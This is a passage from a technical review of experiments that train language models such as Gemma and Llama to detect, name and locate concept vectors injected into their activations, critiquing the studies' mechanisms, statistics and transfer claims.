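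The training improved the model's reports of injections but not its self-knowledge in general, and it made some other kinds of self-report worse. In one test, the researchers slipped hints into questions and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. With the vector, this rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one benchmark and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another, and the replies were about half as long. The model also became worse at recognising text that someone else had written into its reply, catching 16.1% of cases instead of 36.3%. The researchers attribute these effects to the short, confident target sentences.

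### Inside a fully trained Gemma 2 9B

Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied what happens to an injected vector in Gemma 2 9B after their full detection training. At each layer, they subtracted the activations of a clean run from those of an injected run. At layer 28, where they injected the vector, the difference is the vector itself. By layer 41, the last layer, the later layers have transformed it. They averaged the layer 41 differences over the training concepts and called this average the detection direction.

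For 18 held-out concepts, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. The share of the difference's squared length along this direction, which equals the squared cosine, therefore rose from about 4% to about 56%. Vectors for quite different concepts turned towards a common direction over these layers.

Some of that convergence would occur in any model that gives similar answers. The last layer's activations determine the next token, and the trained model starts its reports in a few set ways, such as "I detect" and "Yes". Injections that lead to the same first words must therefore produce last-layer activations with something in common. The projection for "anger", the only concept with reported figures, is consistent with this. The transformed difference strongly favours "Yes" and disfavours "No", while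 the raw vector barely does either.

### Predicting the transformed vector

The researchers then tried to predict the layer 41 difference from the concept vector v with an affine map, which multiplies v by a matrix A and adds a fixed vector b:

Δ̂ = Av + b

With A and b fitted on 140 training concepts, the predictions for 28 held-out concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the measured differences. A map that could only rescale v reached 0.44, so the later layers change the vector's direction as well as lengthening it.

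The researchers added the predicted difference at layer 41, without any injection at layer 28, to test whether it was enough to produce a report.

| What the researchers added | Probability of a detection report |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 0.348 |
| Concept vector at layer 28, as in training | 0.502 |
| Predicted difference at layer 41 | 0.503 |
| Raw concept vector at layer 41 | 0.326 |
| Random vector at layer 41 | 0.309 |

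The predicted difference reproduces the whole effect of a normal injection, an increase in probability of about 0.15 over the clean run. The raw vector does nothing useful at layer 41, so the layers in between must transform it first. These probabilities aren't detection rates, since they are about 0.35 on clean runs even though the model made no false claims in the main test. They may be that high because they depend on opening words that positive and negative replies share.

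The causal test is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. By layer 41, the model has almost nothing left to compute except the next token, so any accurate copy of the final difference should give the same answer. The matrix A also has about 12.8 million entries, fitted to only 140 examples. Many different matrices fit such data perfectly, and the standard choice among them predicts each new difference as a mixture of the 140 measured ones, which already contain the trained answer.

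An affine map can't describe how the model tells a clean run from an injected one. With no injection, v is zero and the true difference is zero by definition, but the map still predicts the fixed vector b. The map describes where a vector ends up once the model has responded to it. Detection must therefore involve a nonlinear step, which would also fit the abrupt rise in Gemma's detection rate between strengths of 0.5 and 2.

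The researchers also compare the map with a constant prediction, b alone, and report a cosine of only 0.31. This is hard to reconcile with the rotation result. The best constant prediction is the average difference, which is the detection direction, and held-out concepts have a cosine of about 0.75 with it. The researchers may have kept the b from the full fit instead of fitting it separately. If the fair comparison is 0.75, knowing which concept was injected improves the cosine by only about 0.1. The researchers do not report a test that adds only the average difference at layer 41, which would show whether detection needs any information about the concept.

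### The role of attention after training

No small group of attention heads accounts for detection in the trained model. Disabling the five most influential heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The researchers also froze the output of whole attention layers at its clean values for three concepts. For "anger", the probability of a detection report fell from 0.723 to 0.535 with layers 29 and 30 frozen, and to 0.393 with layers 29 to 41 frozen. The probability for "love" fell similarly and ended slightly below the clean value of 0.348. For "fear", it rose before falling to 0.393. The researchers say that freezing all these layers eliminates detection, but a small effect remains for "anger" and "fear".

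Attention matters even though the vector is added at the last prompt token, where the reply begins, because the vector changes how that token attends to the rest of the prompt. Many layers seem to contribute to the response.

### Did training redirect an existing pathway?

The model also transforms injected vectors in a regular way with the adapter switched off. An affine map fitted to the untrained Gemma 2 9B reached a cosine of 0.79 on held-out concepts, against 0.83 for the trained model in the same comparison. But adding the predictions of the untrained model's map to the trained model did not produce detection reports. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing pathway towards the answer instead of building a new one.

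The similar scores are weak evidence that the untrained model already detected injections. An added vector persists in the residual stream, and later layers respond to similar inputs in similar ways, so an affine map should predict much of the result in almost any model. A cosine of 0.79 therefore does not show that the untrained model was computing anything about whether an injection had occurred. The failure of the untrained predictions to trigger a report is also unsurprising, since the untrained model reported 0% of injections. Both results would also be expected if training had built a new detector on top of the old layers.

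The studies are hard to combine because they differ in almost everything else.

| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Detection training | None, then one added vector | None | Full LoRA adapter |
| Injection | Layer 37 of 62 | One listed word, at layer 0 or 3 | Last prompt token, at layer 28 of 42 |
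| Parts that affect the report | MLP features, especially in layer 45 | 32 gate heads and one or two router heads | Attention spread over layers 29 to 41 |

There is strong evidence that Gemma 3 27B has some ability to detect injections before it is trained to do so. It already has components that respond to injections and control the answer, and a single constant vector is enough to raise detection sharply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a related pattern in a Qwen model, where intermediate layers carried a signal that the final layers suppressed before it reached the reply.

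This is less clear for the seven fully trained models. Their adapters are large enough to learn new mechanisms, and Gemma 2 9B detected nothing before training when asked a short question. The models' success on held-out concepts makes it very likely that they already represented those concepts, but it doesn't show that they already had a detector.

Two experiments would help to decide the question. One is to train a single added vector in Gemma 2 9B, as Macar and colleagues did in the larger model. If detection rose close to the full adapter's 90.8%, the untrained weights must already contain most of the detector. The other is to train a full adapter on Gemma 3 27B and then reset its gate features to their clean values. A large fall in detection would mean that the trained model still depends on the original circuit, while little or no fall would mean that it detects perturbations in another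 way.

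## Training detection and naming separately

Thompson and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learns to detect an injection also learns to name it, and whether either skill helps with other tasks that seem to need access to the model's own internal state. Fonseca Rivera and Africa could not answer this because they trained both skills at once. Thompson and colleagues trained full LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues traced a detection circuit, but did not look inside the trained model.

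The question came from research on consciousness. Several theories, including Graziano's attention schema theory, link consciousness to a system's internal model of its own mental states. In living things, such a model should help the organism control its attention and predict outcomes, as well as flag irregularities. If detection training gave Gemma such a model, Gemma should improve at more than detection.

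The paper is a project report from the Sentient Futures Project Incubator, where Ackerman gave Thompson feedback. The incubator is a remote, eight-week programme that takes about five hours a week (Sentient Futures, Chapman and colleagues, 2025, *Apply now to the Sentient Futures Project Incubator*). The short schedule may explain why the main experiment is thorough but several follow-up tests are very small.

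### Three weaknesses in earlier tests

Thompson and colleagues thought that a model could pass earlier detection tests without any access to its internal states, for three reasons.

One concern is the size of the vectors. Models in Lindsey's test usually reported nothing until he multiplied the vector by 2 to 4. An activation shifted that far is unusual in size as well as in meaning, so a model might detect only the odd size and then name the concept because the vector pushes it towards that word. Thompson and colleagues therefore trained and tested at a strength of 1, where the added vector is as long as the change that a real prompt about the concept causes at one token.

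This removes the most extreme sizes but not every unusual numerical feature. The researchers add the same vector across the tokens of the prompt, and ordinary text would not shift all of them by the same amount. They did not test random vectors, so their trained detector might respond to any uniform shift, even a meaningless one.

Another weakness is injecting the vector while the model writes, because the model can then infer the concept from its own steered text. Thompson and colleagues inject only over the prompt and ask for very short answers, so the model has almost no text of its own to draw on. The vector can still directly influence the answer, because it is present at the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a stricter design, removing the vector before asking the question.

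The last weakness is that one prompt asks for both detection and naming, so a model may answer "yes" only because that lets it go on to mention the concept. In pilot tests on an untrained model, Thompson and colleagues found that asking only for a one-word "yes" or "no" significantly lowered the detection rate, but they don't report the figures. Lindsey had looked for a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.1 and found no clear sign of it.

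Thompson and colleagues put detection and naming in separate prompts. A detection prompt asks only whether there is an injection, and the model answers with one word, sometimes an arbitrary one such as "east", so it can't go on to name the concept. The naming prompts still combine the two decisions, since they tell the model to name the concept or, if there is none, to give a set phrase such as "no trace", but the detection scores don't depend on those prompts.

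### The nouns, the prompts and the adapters

The researchers chose 500 nouns from a psycholinguistic database that rates words on properties such as abstractness. They picked nouns with ratings close to those of the words Lindsey used, because he had found that some types of noun are much easier to detect than others. They dropped words that might trigger a model's safety training, words that could also be verbs, and near-duplicates such as "robbery" and "stealing". They used 100 nouns to calculate the neutral average and randomly split the rest into 300 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

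The test nouns, which include popes, spears, tulips and friendliness, are therefore new to the model but very similar in kind to the training nouns. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's test set was more varied.

The researchers injected the concept vectors at layer 42 of 62. They combined 20 explanations with 20 instructions to make 400 detection prompts, and the naming task also has 400 prompts. Each prompt appears 30 times in the training data, half the time with an injection, for a total of 12,000 examples per task. The researchers recalculated the vectors every 50 training steps.

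One kind of adapter learned from detection examples alone, and the other from a mix of detection and naming examples. Both learned quickly, and every detection run in the final round stopped improving before finishing one pass through the data.

In the first round of training, a code error kept the vector in place during the model's reply even when the settings called for prompt-only injection. The researchers fixed the error and trained the final adapters in a second round. They report that a strength of 1 and prompt-only injection worked as well as stronger injections or injections that continued through the reply.

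### Results on 50 new nouns

The untrained model often ignored the instructions and wrote whole paragraphs, so the researchers gave it a system prompt telling it to answer from introspection and add nothing else. The table compares this prompted model with the trained models.

| Model | Detected | False positives | Named the concept | Correctly said there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with system prompt | 37.2% | 75.4% | 0% | 51.8% |
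| Trained on detection only | 100% | 0% | 2.6% | 50.6% |
| Trained on detection and naming | 100% | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |

The last two columns come from the naming prompts. The naming-trained model's errors included near misses, such as "perspicuity" for "perception", so 84.6% slightly understates how often its answer was roughly right.

The untrained model did worse than guessing. It claimed an injection twice as often on clean runs as on injected ones, and its average accuracy over the two kinds of run was 30.9%. Reversing every answer would have raised that to 69.1%, so its answers already depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction.

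Macar and colleagues tested the same untrained model and found about 38% detection with no false positives. They used stronger injections, which might explain a difference in detection. But false positives occur on runs without an injection, so the gap between 0% and 75.4% must come from the prompts or the scoring. The instruction to answer from introspection may encourage the model to claim that it has detected something. Either way, 37.2% detection with 75.4% false positives is a poor estimate of what untrained Gemma can do, and comparing the trained model with it exaggerates the gain from training.

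### How many clean trials there were

Thompson and colleagues describe a test set of ten prompts, each used five times with an injection and five times without. That would make 50 injected and 50 clean trials, so every percentage would be a multiple of 2 and a score of 84.6% would be impossible.

All the reported rates are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which fits 500 perturbed and 500 clean trials. If so, the naming-trained model named the concept in 423 of the 500 perturbed trials, and the untrained model gave false alarms in 377 of the 500 clean ones. The simplest design with these counts would pair each of the ten prompts with each of the 50 test nouns and add 500 clean runs.

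If the 500 clean runs were independent, seeing no false alarms would mean a true false-positive rate of at most about 0.6%. But clean runs have no noun to vary, so they are probably 50 repeats of each of ten prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, there are only ten different clean tests, and a true rate as high as 26% could produce no false alarms in ten.

The ten prompts also come from the 400 used in training, so a clean test run is an exact copy of a kind of example on which the researchers trained the model to answer "no". The model could not have passed by memorising the wording, because the same prompts also appeared with injections, but it could have learned what its activations normally look like on those prompts. The 0% therefore does not show how often the model would raise a false alarm on text it had never seen.

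Injected runs are less of a problem because the nouns were new. But the 500 trials reuse 50 nouns, so they aren't independent. If the model names some nouns nearly every time and others hardly ever, the effective sample size is closer to 50, and the margin of error on the 84.6% is about 10 points instead of 3.

### Detecting without naming

Detection training taught the model to tell whether there was an injection, but not to name what was injected. The naming rate rose from 0% to 2.6%, or 13 trials in 500. If each noun appeared in ten trials, two easily named nouns could account for all 13.

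When nothing is injected, the correct response to the naming prompt is the set phrase for "nothing". The detection-trained model gave that phrase on 50.6% of clean runs, slightly less often than the untrained model, even though it tells clean runs from injected ones perfectly on the detection task. Its training therefore didn't carry over even to detecting injections under different instructions. Thompson and colleagues don't report what it answered instead, so it may have habitually given one of the two answer words it had learned, or it may only be able to detect injections with familiar prompts.

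A gap between detecting and naming concepts is also plausible because the two may rely on different mechanisms. Macar and colleagues concluded that Gemma 3 27B uses partly different circuitry for identification and detection. A model can answer "yes" using only a signal shared by all concepts, like the one in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma 2 9B, so detection-only training does not require it to track which concept caused the signal.

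Neither the 84.6% naming rate nor Fonseca Rivera and Africa's was compared with the untrained model's naming rate after a pre-written admission, so part of the 84.6% could be ordinary steering. The untrained model's 0% shows that the vector alone does not make the model say the word at a strength of 1. But that model could also have failed because it misunderstood the task or declined it.

Activation oracles separate the two skills in the opposite way, since they describe activations without having to detect them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about activations recorded from another run of the same model or of a fine-tuned copy, such as whether the recorded text expresses a positive sentiment. The prompt states which layer the activations came from and contains a placeholder token for each one. After the second layer, the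 code adds each recorded activation at its placeholder, scaled to match the length of the vector already there. The training set has about a million examples, including questions about the model's instructions and a task of predicting nearby words. Because the prompt announces the activations and marks their positions, the oracle never has to decide whether anything is there. A false-positive rate would therefore have no meaning, and an oracle's accuracy doesn't show whether a model would report an injection that nobody had mentioned. The researchers also didn't train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it often answers when its confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often vague, and that they confidently made things up when pressed for details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere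 and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and got more specific answers, but their oracles still hallucinated frequently.

### The yes-bias check

To check for yes-bias, Thompson and colleagues asked 24 yes-or-no questions with and without an injection. Ten were about general facts, such as whether covalent bonds create ions, ten were about the model itself, and four were about introspection in general. One of those four was whether the model could tell at which layer a researcher had added a steering vector.

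Lower-rank adapters, which have fewer trainable weights, were generally more likely to answer "yes" wrongly under injection. The researchers expected this, since a general tendency to answer "yes" takes fewer weights to store than a response specific to questions about injection. Rank-4 adapters also reached high accuracy on the main task, so a model can have high detection accuracy and still be biased towards "yes", even when some training prompts use arbitrary answer words.

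The researchers chose rank 64 for the final adapters because it showed the least bias with no loss of detection. That is a sensible choice, but the sample is too small to show that the bias is gone. One answer changes the score by 10 percentage points on the factual questions and 25 on the introspective ones. A model that got all four introspective questions right could still have a true error rate of about 50%. The researchers also chose the best of several ranks using the same 24 questions, so rank 64 may have done best partly by chance. They could not include rank 32 in the comparison because those runs crashed.

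A check on general knowledge, using 35 questions from a standard benchmark, has the same limit. It could reveal serious damage from training but not a loss of a few points.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a much larger check on untrained Qwen and Llama models. The researchers asked 20 unrelated questions with each of ten concepts injected at 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 steered trials per question and 15,000 per model. A test of this size can show whether the bias appears only at certain layers or strengths. Thompson and colleagues used a similar number of questions but tested one layer and one strength.

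### Thinking about a concept on request

The first test of transfer, which followed an experiment by Lindsey, measured whether the trained models had become better at controlling their own activations. The model had to copy the sentence "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories" while thinking about a concept, such as fuel, and then copy it again while not thinking about the concept. If the model can control its internal states, its activations should point more towards the concept the first time.

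Let Pᵢ be the activation at token i under the instruction to think about the concept, Nᵢ the activation under the instruction not to, v the concept vector, and m the number of tokens. The score is the average difference in cosine similarity:

D = (1/m) Σ [cos(Pᵢ, v) − cos(Nᵢ, v)]

The researchers then calculated an effect size by dividing D by its standard deviation across all 50 test vectors, measured on the same pair of replies. If D is 0.02 for "fuel" and the standard deviation is 0.01, the effect size is 2.

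Detection training raised the effect sizes slightly (p = 0.12), and training on both tasks lowered them slightly (p = 0.06). Neither change is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 50 paired changes by size and adds up the ranks of those in one direction. If training had no effect, this sum would average 637.5 with a standard deviation of about 104. The reported sums of 758 and 478 are 1.16 and 1.54 standard deviations from that average, which matches the reported p-values only if each test was one-sided, in the direction of the observed change. Two-sided tests, the usual choice when a change could go either way, give about 0.24 and 0.12, so the evidence for the second change is weaker than its reported p-value suggests.

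There is no good evidence that training helped or harmed concept control, but it may still have had an effect. With 50 words, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.4 standard deviations of the paired differences, and it would often miss a smaller one.

Cosine similarity was also an insensitive measure. The LessWrong post *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b* reports the same experiment on the untrained model with 50 sentences instead of one. Gemma represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it, but cosine similarity barely showed the effect. A set of sparse autoencoder features and a module that turns activations into text both showed it clearly. A language model rated how clearly each text referred to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54.4 when Gemma was thinking about the concept and 1.2 when it was trying not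 to.

The same researcher found that concept vectors taken from the last prompt token in Gemma were poor at distinguishing text about a concept from unrelated text. Vectors taken from the tokens of the concept word did better. Thompson and colleagues used the last prompt token, so a real gain from detection training could have gone unnoticed.

Untrained Gemma also often failed to copy the sentence exactly. It changed the wording in 712 of the 2,500 replies where it was supposed to think about a concept, usually by mentioning the concept. The LessWrong researcher excluded those replies. Thompson and colleagues don't mention doing so, and a reply that contains the concept word could raise the score even if the model wasn't controlling its activations.

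### Category, location and opposite

In the second set of transfer tests, the researchers told the model that they were injecting a vector for some concept. They then asked whether the concept was living, where one might find it, or what its opposite was, rather than asking for its name. A model that only outputs the word it is steered towards should fail, because the questions require working out something about the concept. The researchers tested each question on six concepts. The table shows some of the replies.

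| Injected concept | Question | Untrained | Detection only | Detection and naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popes | Living or nonliving | Living | Living | Popes |
| Spears | Living or nonliving | Living | Living | Living |
| Soccer | Location | Among cheering crowds | Golf course | Soccer pitch |
| Tulips | Location | A palace or a festival | The Mediterranean | The tulip festival |
| Champions | Opposite | Chaos | Chaos | Champions |
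| Friendliness | Opposite | Conflict | Joyful grief | Shriekingly sweet |

The models did badly, and training didn't visibly help. In the first test, all three answered "living" for every concept, apart from the one reply of "Popes". Three of the six concepts were living, so always answering "living" is right half the time. Festivals and marketplaces came up as locations for sheep, detectives and performances alike, and the untrained model gave "chaos" as the opposite of champions, sensitivity and damage. These look like stock answers with little connection to the injected concept.

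The naming-trained model revealed the concept in 4 of its 18 replies, although the prompt told it not to. Information about the concept was reaching its output, but the model repeated the word instead of using that information to answer. This fits the researchers' suspicion that naming uses a short path from vector to word. The naming examples could also have caused it, because they trained the model to reply to an injection with exactly that word.

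Thompson and colleagues kept these tests small so they could judge the replies by eye, and they didn't run a larger version because the trained models seemed no better than the untrained one. That is understandable, but six concepts per question are too few to reveal a moderate improvement. They also didn't run a comparison with the concept written in the prompt, which would show whether Gemma can follow these instructions at all when the prompt states the concept.

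### Do the results count against self-modelling?

Thompson and colleagues conclude that detection and naming may have little to do with the internal self-modelling that matters for theories of consciousness. Their best evidence is that detection training didn't carry over to naming, whereas a model with a general picture of its own activations should be able to use it for both. This result comes from their largest test, and the difference between 2.6% and 84.6% is far too big to be chance.

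But fine-tuning often teaches a narrow response to a particular kind of prompt, whatever abilities the model already has. The detection adapter learned to choose between two answer words and stopped improving within one pass through the data. A model could have a rich representation of its own states and still fail to use it when given instructions that its training never covered. The model failed to say "nothing" on half of the clean naming runs, which suggests that this happened. Failed transfer is therefore much weaker evidence against self-modelling than successful transfer would have been for it.

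The concept control and category question results add little, because neither test could have found a modest gain. Injecting random vectors of the same length into the detection-trained model would more directly test the researchers' main alternative explanation, that training produced a simple anomaly detector. If the model reported those vectors as readily as the one for tulips, its 100% detection rate would have nothing to do with concepts.

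They suggest reversing the experiment by training a model to think about concepts on request and then measuring whether it detects injections better. They argue that in humans the need to control attention probably came before introspection, so control may be the better skill to train first. They also suggest replacing the more or less random nouns with concepts that a model must track closely in its work, such as those in coding or mathematics.

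## Training small models to locate a perturbed sentence

Thompson and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights. Hahami, Sinha and Jain, who introduced Introspection Fine-Tuning, used much smaller models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained the models to say which sentence had been perturbed, because steering makes small models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In an earlier test of six Llama and Gemma models without this training, larger models generally located the perturbed sentence more often, and Llama 1B did no better than guessing.

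### The training recipe

The researchers used 950 concepts for training and kept 50 others for testing. Some are concrete nouns, such as agate and albatross, and the rest are pairs of opposed ideas, such as cooperation and competition. They built each training example in five steps:

1. Draw ten sentences at random from a pool of 100 neutral ones, and number them.
2. Choose one of the ten sentences at random, and an injection strength of 1, 2, 5 or 10.
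3. Choose the injection layer. In the fixed-layer version this is always layer 3. In the random-layer version it is layer 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15.
4. Rescale the vector to length 1, multiply it by the strength, and add it to every token of the chosen sentence.
5. Ask the model where the injected thought is, and write the start of its reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE".

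The next token should be the sentence number. The loss compares only the ten possible numbers.

Each pass covers 1,000 examples and updates a rank-16 LoRA adapter 125 times. The best 1B model needed two passes, or 2,000 examples. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used several times as many examples, although they also trained their models to name concepts and reject noise.

The researchers compared training with concept vectors, training with random Gaussian vectors, and training with concept vectors and a longer target, in which the model gives the sentence number and then names the concept. They call the third version "reasoning", although its target contains no reasoning. The loss for this version covers the sentence number and the tokens of the concept's name.

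The text gives no clue to the right answer, because the code chooses the sentence at random. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The researchers trained models, including Llama 3.2 1B, to report a single number from their own activations, such as the activity of one neuron. After ordinary supervised training, the reports were accurate on new text, but they mostly did not change to match when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value during the run. The models had learned to predict the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Training on overwritten values largely fixed the problem. Introspection Fine-Tuning already includes this safeguard, because a model that did not use the injection could not exceed 10% accuracy.

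### Localisation results

The table gives the average localisation accuracy on the 50 held-out concepts, across all the layers and strengths tested. Guessing scores 10%.

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Gaussian vectors, fixed layer | 19.2% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| Concept vectors, fixed layer | 28.2% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| Concept vectors and names, fixed layer | 30.2% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
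| Gaussian vectors, random layers | 14.9% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Concept vectors, random layers | **60.6%** | **34.7%** | **28.3%** |
| Concept vectors and names, random layers | 55.5% | 20.2% | 21.4% |

Concept vectors at random layers gave the best result for every model. Adding the name to the target lowered localisation in all three models when the layers were random. A name can take several tokens and the sentence number takes one, so the name may have dominated the loss.

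The researchers tested the model after every training pass and reported the best result, using the same 50 concepts to choose the pass and to score it. This makes the scores slightly too high. It can't account for a gain of 51 points, but it makes differences of two or three points hard to interpret, especially because the table gives one score per condition and no spread across repeated runs.

### Why the averages are so low

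Before training, the 3B and 8B models located the perturbed sentence 100% of the time at their best combination of layer and strength. Their averages are low because most combinations are much harder.

Some of the injections are weak compared with the model's ordinary activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports that an ordinary activation at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B has a length of about 2.5, so strengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10 are about 0.4, 0.8, 2 and 4 times that length.

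Late injections are harder still, because the model needs several layers to turn a perturbation into an answer, and a vector added at layer 20 leaves too few. In their earlier study of the 8B model, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2 into one of five sentences, so guessing would score 20%. The attention heads all shifted towards the right sentence in the next layer, but the logit lens, applied to the last token, gave the right number on only 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20.

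Even a small change in injection depth can affect accuracy. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports that the base version of OLMo 3 32B had 89.6% accuracy for injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6, with the same injection strength relative to ordinary activations.

One way to read the averages is to imagine a model that is perfect at some settings and guesses at the rest. If f is the share of settings where it is perfect, its average is

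average = 10% + 90% × f

On this reading, training raised the share of settings in which the 8B model could do the task from 8% to 20%, and the share for the 3B model from 5% to 27%. Real accuracy varies more gradually, so these figures only illustrate the kind of gain. Both models could already do the task in some settings, and training let them do it in more.

By contrast, the 1B model scored at most 15.4% at any setting before training and averaged 60.6% across all settings afterward. This is the paper's strongest evidence that training can produce an ability that the untrained model didn't show at any setting.

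### Random layers against a fixed layer

The 1B model scored 60.6% when trained at random layers and 28.2% when trained at layer 3 alone. The researchers conclude that a model learns more when it has to generalise across layers. But part of the advantage arises because the test averages over many layers, and the random-layer model had trained on more of them.

A model trained at one layer can be expected to struggle at others. The researchers compute each concept vector at the layer where they inject it, so the vectors for "albatross" at layers 3 and 12 are different. The number of layers left to process the vector also changes. Tang and colleagues found the same limit in their neuron experiments, where training carried over to new token positions but not to new layers or neurons. Covering more layers and neurons took more data.

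This may also explain why the smallest model ended up far ahead of the largest. Layers 0 to 15 make up all of Llama 1B, but only about half of the 3B and 8B models, which have 28 and 32 layers. If the test averages include later layers, the larger models were tested on many layers they weren't trained on. Scores for each layer, before and after training, would show whether this is right.

Layer 15 is the last layer of the 1B model. If the code adds the vector after that layer has run, as is usual, no later attention can carry information from the perturbed sentence to the last token, so the injection can't affect the answer. One in six of the random-layer examples would then have been useless for training the 1B model.

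### Training on random vectors

Training on Gaussian noise raised the 1B model's score only to 14.9% at random layers and 19.2% at the fixed layer. The test used concept vectors, which these models had not trained on. The low scores show that training on noise transfers poorly to concepts, but they don't measure how well the models learned to locate noise.

One explanation is that random vectors leave too faint a trace, but the evidence is mixed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* trained a linear probe to find the perturbed sentence from the last token's activation in the OLMo base model. The probe was right on 80.2% of trials with random vectors and 86.1% with concept vectors, so the location of a random vector reaches the end of the prompt almost as reliably as that of a concept vector. The model itself answered correctly on 32.6% and 42.8% of trials, respectively. Fornasiere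 and colleagues found that untrained models locate Gaussian noise well, even when only the first third of the layers receive it. But they drew new random numbers for every token, whereas Hahami, Sinha and Jain added one random vector to the whole sentence. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, untrained models located single random vectors less often than chance.

The Gaussian results for the larger models, 3B and 8B, may not be valid, because their rows in the paper's main results are identical to the untrained rows. The appendix doesn't explain why. In its figures, the Gaussian results for the 3B model trained at random layers again match the untrained model exactly, at 14.4% for localisation and 41.6% for strength comparison. The 8B model scores exactly 10.0% on both tasks in both Gaussian conditions and in the fixed-layer condition with names.

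Neither pattern looks like a trained model's results. If the adapter had changed the 3B model at all, at least one of its two scores would almost certainly have moved by a tenth of a point or more. Even a model that always answers "1" would score 50% on strength comparison, because the task has two possible answers and each pair of strengths appears in both orders. The 10.0% score therefore looks like a placeholder or a broken run. In the table of general-ability scores, the 8B model with fixed-layer Gaussian training also has exactly the untrained scores on both benchmarks, which suggests that they don't come from a trained model either.

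The appendix states that all the adapter weights start at zero, which would explain the unchanged models if it were literally true. The update to each of the adapter's two matrices is proportional to the other matrix, so if both started at zero, neither could ever change. But this is probably loose wording, because standard LoRA starts only one matrix at zero and most of the runs clearly did learn. More likely, some runs failed or the researchers filled in the untrained models' scores.

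The claim that noise training fails therefore rests on the 1B model and the fixed-layer 3B model, whose score rose from 14.4% to 16.4%. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, learned to report random directions, at least when asked whether a change occurred.

### Does the skill transfer to comparing strengths?

The researchers also tested the models on strength comparison, a task the models had not been trained on. The pairs of strengths were 1 and 5, 2 and 10, and 10 and 50, each in both orders. Random guessing scores 50%.

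| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Gaussian vectors, fixed layer | 41.7% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| Concept vectors, fixed layer | 35.4% | 43.7% | 52.6% |
| Concept vectors and names, fixed layer | 41.0% | 42.9% | 10.0% |
| Gaussian vectors, random layers | 37.6% | 41.6% | 10.0% |
| Concept vectors, random layers | 47.8% | 42.5% | 48.1% |
| Concept vectors and names, random layers | 52.2% | 41.6% | 44.9% |

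The paper's summary reports that the gains generalise to strength comparison, with the 1B model rising from 30.2% to 52.2%. It gives this figure alongside 60.6% for localisation, but the two come from different models. The model that reached 60.6% on localisation scored 47.8% on strength comparison. The model that reached 52.2% on strength comparison was trained with concept names and scored 55.5% on localisation.

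The larger problem is that 52.2% is about chance. The increase is large only because the untrained model scored far below chance. A fixed preference for one sentence number can't explain the low score, because the researchers swap the strengths. Either the untrained model tended to pick the weaker injection, or the scoring counted some other reply as wrong. If it was picking the weaker injection, reversing all its answers would have given 69.8%, so its answers carried more information about strength before training than after. Training would then have removed a wrong tendency without adding the ability to compare strengths.

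No model in the table averages above 52.6%, and the 3B model barely moved. The researchers' own test makes high averages difficult, because Llama models rescale each activation before every attention and MLP step, so that those steps depend mainly on its direction. Take an ordinary activation of length 2.5 and add a vector at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the result and the vector shows how much the injection dominates:

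| Pair of strengths | Cosine, weaker injection | Cosine, stronger injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 50 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

In the last pair, the two sentences look almost the same after rescaling because both injections are much larger than the original activation. A strength of 50 is also five times the highest strength used in training.

A model with a low average can still score high at its best setting. Untrained Llama 8B averaged 44.1% here, but it reached 83% at its best setting in the earlier study by Hahami and colleagues. So the trained 1B model might be well above 50% at some settings and below it at others. But the best score across many settings is partly due to chance. The paragraph introducing the appendix table gives ten trials for each combination of layer and strengths, while the description of the test suggests ten for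 each concept within each combination. With only ten trials, or 20 answers, per combination, a model answering at random would reach about 70% at the best of 18 combinations. A high best score after training would be good evidence of transfer only if the model also scored high on new trials at the same setting.

### No clean runs and no new sentences

Every training and test run includes a perturbed sentence, and the researchers supply the model's admission that it detects something. The runs therefore can't be used to measure a false-positive rate or to show whether training made the models better at noticing that a perturbation had occurred. The test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* accepts "none" as an answer and could be run on the trained models without changes, but nobody appears to have done so.

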